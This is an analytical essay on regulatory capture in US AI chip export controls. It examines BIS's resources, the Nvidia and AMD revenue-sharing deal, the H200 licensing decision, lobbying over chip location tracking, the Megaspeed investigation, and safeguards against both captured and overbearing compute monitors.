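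Capture also comes in degrees. In weak capture, companies make a regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with it. In strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it completely. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer. This is fairly reassuring for export controls, which can slow a rival even if they leak, but less so for a ban on dangerous training runs, because an exemption for one well-connected company could defeat the ban's purpose.

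### A small agency with a large job

By most accounts, BIS is short of resources. CSIS says it lacks the scale, tools and reach to monitor chips across global supply chains, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls its resources "extremely constrained". In fiscal year 2023, BIS had a budget of about $191 million and around a dozen export control officers abroad. It completed roughly 1,500 end-use checks that year, covering chips, aircraft parts, machine tools and everything else it controls. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026, less than a tenth of what one buyer in the Supermicro case allegedly spent on servers.

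The number of checks is less inadequate than it sounds. Epoch AI's estimates imply that 18 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or about 4 million H100-equivalents, was outside the United States and China at the end of 2025. At 10,000 per site, they would fill 400 sites, and 1,500 checks a year would be enough to visit each site almost four times. At 1,000 per site, each would get a visit every two or three years. But BIS would have to neglect all its other work, and the host countries would have to let its officers in.

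In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) said that prosecutors had charged seventeen people in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under President Trump. It also said that penalties in export control cases had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. These are real achievements, but the figures cover only the violations that investigators found. Total penalties are also a poor measure of an agency's reach, because one or two large settlements can multiply them.

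Outsiders can find it hard to tell an overstretched agency from a captured one, since both leave violations unpunished. One way is to compare how the agency handles similar leads. An overstretched agency will be slow with all of them, whereas a captured one will be slower with those that implicate a powerful company.

### Fifteen per cent of the revenue

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from sales of certain AI chips to China, including Nvidia's H20, in return for export licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent.

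The administration argued that the H20 was far behind Nvidia's best chips, that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and that the public deserved a share of the profits. Critics replied that a payment does not make a chip less useful to a foreign army. They also raised legal objections, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 law forbids fees for licence applications.

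The deal meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The law sets a public purpose, and there is a good argument that policy moved away from it. The government should have refused the licences if the chips were dangerous, and it had no security reason to demand money if they were safe. Nvidia had also campaigned openly for permission to sell. But the payment was the government's idea and cost the companies money, so industry pressure explains the licences much better than it explains the price, and the deal as a whole is better described as political direction than as capture.

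Under the arrangement, the government earns money from sales it is supposed to restrict, a problem the test was not designed to find. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 restriction. Fifteen per cent of a similar amount would be $2.7 billion, more than eleven times BIS's budget for 2026. An official who wanted to refuse a licence would have to explain the lost revenue to the White House, even if no company had lobbied anyone.

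### The H200 decision

On 13 January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as the H200, which is much better than the H20, to China. It now considers each application separately. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the conditions. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and sales must not delay American orders. Sellers must identify the chips' users, including remote users. The chips must also pass through a testing laboratory in the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, which allows the US government to collect a 25 per cent import tariff.

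Tang and Tran cite an estimate that Chinese buyers could obtain just under a million H200s under this policy, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100 but has more memory. A million H200s would therefore be about one and a half times the median estimate of all AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. If each chip sold for $30,000, the tariff would bring in about $7.5 billion.

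Supporters could point out that, unlike smuggling, these sales would be recorded and made to named customers, and that Nvidia's best chips remain banned. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can verify how a chip is used once it is in China. They also think the policy fails at its apparent long-term goal of keeping Chinese companies on American chips, because Beijing limits imports and reportedly makes some buyers purchase domestic chips too.

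On the public evidence, the H200 decision may be an unwise policy that a company encouraged, but capture is unproven. Some months before the decision, the chip historian Chris Miller told Transformer that White House policy had shifted towards American chip companies' market share. That shift fits the second part of the test if the public purpose is security, but the administration can answer that market share serves security by keeping rivals dependent. Nvidia clearly wanted the change and asked for it, but nobody has shown how much its requests mattered compared with the president's own wish for revenue and a trade agreement with China.

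### Lobbying over chip tracking

The lobbying over the Chip Security Act is better documented. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade bodies asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements and to start with a full review of their feasibility, according to Transformer.

The Semiconductor Industry Association later called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them. In Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he says the company's reaction to safeguards in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster is the only source for this claim. But Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, had said before introducing the bill that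 much of the technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

His account doesn't prove that the trade association lied. The association speaks for many companies, and a requirement that is easy for Nvidia might be hard for a smaller chip designer. It also said only that the requirement was "potentially infeasible." Nvidia had a commercial worry too, since foreign customers might not trust a chip that reports its location. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. The risk of losing sales is a legitimate reason to oppose the bill, but legislators could have weighed it more fairly if the industry had not presented the problem as a technical one.

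In October 2026, MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia whether its Fleet Intelligence software could prevent smuggling. Nvidia avoided the question and said that governments and the media had found only insignificant chip diversion, "a drop in the bucket" beside China's domestic computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

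The industry clearly acted deliberately here, so the doubtful part of the test is whether policy moved. The revised bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require tracking, compared with 180 days in the original, and accepts inspections as an alternative to signals from the chip. The trade bodies may have brought this about, but a careful legislator might also choose a longer deadline for a new technology. By early December the bill was close to passing despite the lobbying. Failed lobbying is not capture, and the better test will come when the Commerce Department writes the detailed rules, with fewer people watching.

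Other companies want those rules to be strict. Perlo (2026), in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, reports that a group of firms that track shipments of sensitive technology has backed the bill. The firms may well be right about its merits, but they could also gain customers from it. If the department favoured their products over cheaper ping checks without a good reason, that would also be capture by a different industry.

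### An email about Megaspeed

*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report of a more serious allegation, about BIS's investigation of Megaspeed. BIS agents had been examining Megaspeed since 2024. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed them that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to handle the case strictly by the book. Some officials still thought the contact broke procedure. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the case.

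The joint statement of 17 November 2026 has a different emphasis and does not mention the email. It says that Commerce asked Nvidia for its records in May 2025, that BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed in June and interviewed its chief executive, and that the Justice Department took the lead in the criminal case after this visit.

Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes that most of the newspaper account comes from unnamed officials. It also reports that Singapore asked for American help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance". It quotes Trump as saying of his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." Democrats in Congress are now investigating whether Nvidia's contacts influenced the inquiry, according to Outlook India's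 *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026).

This case has a clear public purpose, enforcing export law, and a reported approach by the company, but no evidence that the approach changed anything. Prosecutors often take over serious cases, and the charges of 8 December over servers allegedly meant for Megaspeed suggest that this one was not dropped. Dated records could settle much of the dispute. If the Justice Department asked for the case before Nvidia's lawyer wrote, the email cannot have caused the transfer. If it asked shortly afterwards, investigators would need to know who suggested the request.

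### How AI companies influence policy

Accounts of single episodes depend on leaks, so Kevin Wei and three co-authors tried a more systematic approach in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with two current or former congressional staffers, five academics and researchers, six people from American think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, and four policy specialists from Europe. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most for AI. Two of the co-authors then classified the answers independently.

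| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Steer attention towards some problems and solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials at meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers or supply them with computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select facts about their systems | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from the prestige of technical experts and executives | 7 |
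| Media capture | Sponsor articles and events, befriend journalists | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, the outcome that Stigler's theory emphasises. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence they had.

The counts indicate what informed people thought in early 2024, but they do not measure how much each channel changes policy. The sample is small and not random, and the list of channels may have prompted some answers. The United States, Britain and the European Union were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI at the time, so the study is more useful for understanding how companies shape laws than how they might influence an inspector.

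Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they identify 249 instances of capture mechanisms and want governments to treat capture as an emergency. But a mechanism is only the third part of Carpenter and Moss's test. A large number of attempts to influence policy is a reason to investigate the result of each one, since some will have failed.

### Depending on the companies for facts

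*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains why AI regulators are especially exposed to capture. The technology changes quickly, the companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few of them hold most of the resources. Policymakers who recognise their ignorance look for experts, and many of the best ones work for those companies.

A compute monitor may depend on companies for their data as well as their expertise. Nvidia's software reports which chips respond and from where. If BIS relied on that software and 4,000 chips stopped responding, it would find out only if Nvidia told it, and it might have to ask Nvidia whether that number was normal. Nvidia could say the chips were down for routine maintenance, which would often be true, and BIS would have no figures of its own to check the explanation against.

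Career incentives add to the difficulty. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study compared AI to nuclear power in the 1950s, when few credible specialists worked outside the industry or would turn down a later job in it. Another said that third parties, including companies, fund some government posts that have no public money. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, which they know better than anyone else in the room. An agency checking a declared training run has to deal with those details, so it needs its own engineers.

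Some writers conclude that governments should not create a central AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that many groups besides AI companies would try to sway it, including teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose livelihoods AI may threaten. This is a good reason not to assume that all pressure will favour weak rules, but it is a weaker argument for private oversight, because Wei and colleagues found that private auditors and standards bodies can also depend on AI companies.

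### When the monitor is too strong

A well-funded and independent agency could do a different kind of harm by misusing what it learns. If it knows where every AI chip is and who rents it, it also knows a lot about companies' plans, laboratories' experiments and perhaps political opponents' projects. Officials could use this knowledge selectively, for instance by investigating a critic's data centre while ignoring a friend's. Case-by-case licensing already gives them some room to do this, because US law keeps most licensing information confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare decisions.

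Secrecy makes such misuse harder to stop. After the attacks of September 2001, the US National Security Agency used a law on business records to collect data on millions of Americans' phone calls. A secret court repeatedly approved the programme after hearing only the government's side, and the public found out in 2013 because a contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked documents. Secrecy could also hide misuse of compute monitoring. Tang and Tran ask whether intelligence agencies are now best placed to make export controls credible. They may be, but they are also the hardest agencies for outsiders to check.

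The proposed powers are growing. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and a chip could not connect until somebody had verified its licence. This would be far more effective against smuggling than a location check, because a stolen chip would be useless. It would also allow a government to shut down a data centre remotely. CSIS compares the Chip Security Act to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that provoked a worldwide backlash because the government would have held a key to it. The comparison seems unfair to the Chip Security Act, whose draft avoids remote "kill switches", but it is a reasonable warning about an operating licence.

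Monitoring can also strengthen the largest companies. Suppose that audits and equipment cost $1 million a year at each site. That is about 0.003 per cent of the price of the $35 billion New Carlisle data centre, but almost 7 per cent of the price of a $15 million cluster of 290 chips. High thresholds avoid this problem by exempting small operators, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. But an authority that lowers its threshold every year to keep up with better algorithms will eventually have to monitor small operators too.

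Monitoring closely enough to catch evasion reduces privacy. The experts Tang and Tran consulted noted that a customer could divide one large job among about ten clusters, so a cloud company would have to look for jobs a tenth of the size. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP over 100 days, the company would have to examine everyone who rents at least 290 chips, rather than at least 2,900. To find out whether ten such customers are really one, it would need to compare their payment details, identities and working patterns. Most of the customers it examined would be researchers, start-ups and ordinary businesses. Some of the experts replied that typical workloads are so much smaller than leading training runs that most users would still fall below a well-chosen threshold.

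### What defenders of monitoring reply

*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that banning advanced AI research would be a big change for the AI industry but a small one for the state. Governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and nuclear arms treaties did not produce totalitarianism. It adds that a ban would not need to intrude much on ordinary people, because advanced AI still takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Governments would have to obey the ban too, so it would not give them a powerful technology that others lacked.

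This argument is persuasive for monitoring today. Inspecting a few hundred large data centres threatens the average person's freedom much less than many powers that states already have. But the argument depends on acting early, as the paper acknowledges. It says that in ten years people may be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop unless governments also stop progress in chips and algorithms. If that part of the ban failed, the authority would have to either monitor far more people or admit that it could no longer enforce the rule, and agencies seldom admit that voluntarily.

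### Which safeguards would help

A government can reduce its dependence on companies by hiring its own experts, as Wei and colleagues recommend. They also suggest independent research funding, stricter rules on moving between government and industry, and more disclosure of lobbying, though most of their interviewees doubted that disclosure alone was enough. The most useful purchases for a compute monitor would be its own landmark servers and a small cluster for repeating declared work, since both produce evidence that no company has selected.

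Rival inspectors offer another protection. The audit agency GAO has checked the Commerce Department's work on export controls since the 1990s, when it criticised the department's evidence and counted its unfinished visits. In an international agreement, inspectors from competing countries would have good reason to expose each other's omissions. Suppose each of two inspectorates has a 20 per cent chance of overlooking a violation because of pressure from a company. If their failures are independent, both will overlook it only 4 per cent of the time. If both rely on the same company's records, the figure could be as high as 20 per cent, so a second inspectorate adds much less protection without a second source of data. It also gives more people access to secrets.

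Published statistics would help most if they included the results of random visits. If BIS visited 200 foreign sites at random and found chips missing at six, it could estimate that chips were missing at about 3 per cent of sites, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 1 to 6 per cent. Nobody has a comparable figure now, which is why estimates of smuggling depend heavily on a guessed detection rate. The agency could also publish how long it takes to act on leads about large and small companies, which would make favouritism easier to spot. It would have to leave out details that smugglers could use to work out where it was not looking.

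Courts protect better against an overbearing agency than against a captured one. A company that loses a licence has a reason to sue, while the public usually has no standing to sue when the agency grants one too easily. In the 15 per cent deal, for example, the companies best placed to challenge the payment had agreed to it. American export law also exempts BIS from most of the ordinary rules under which courts review agencies' decisions. An authority with the power to switch off data centres would need much stronger judicial review, with judges who hear from both sides.

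Expiry dates force legislators to vote again on powers granted in an emergency. The expiry date worked for the phone records programme, but only after the leak. Before then, Congress had renewed the law several times while most of the public knew nothing about the programme. In May 2015, with the law about to expire, an appeals court ruled that it did not authorise the bulk collection, and Congress voted the next month to end it.

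Export controls have a less encouraging history. The previous export control law expired in 2001, but presidents kept its rules in force for 17 years by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year. An expiry date therefore restrains a government only if the powers actually end when nobody renews them. But if powers over AI did end this way, a developer with a secret stock of chips could wait for the date to pass.
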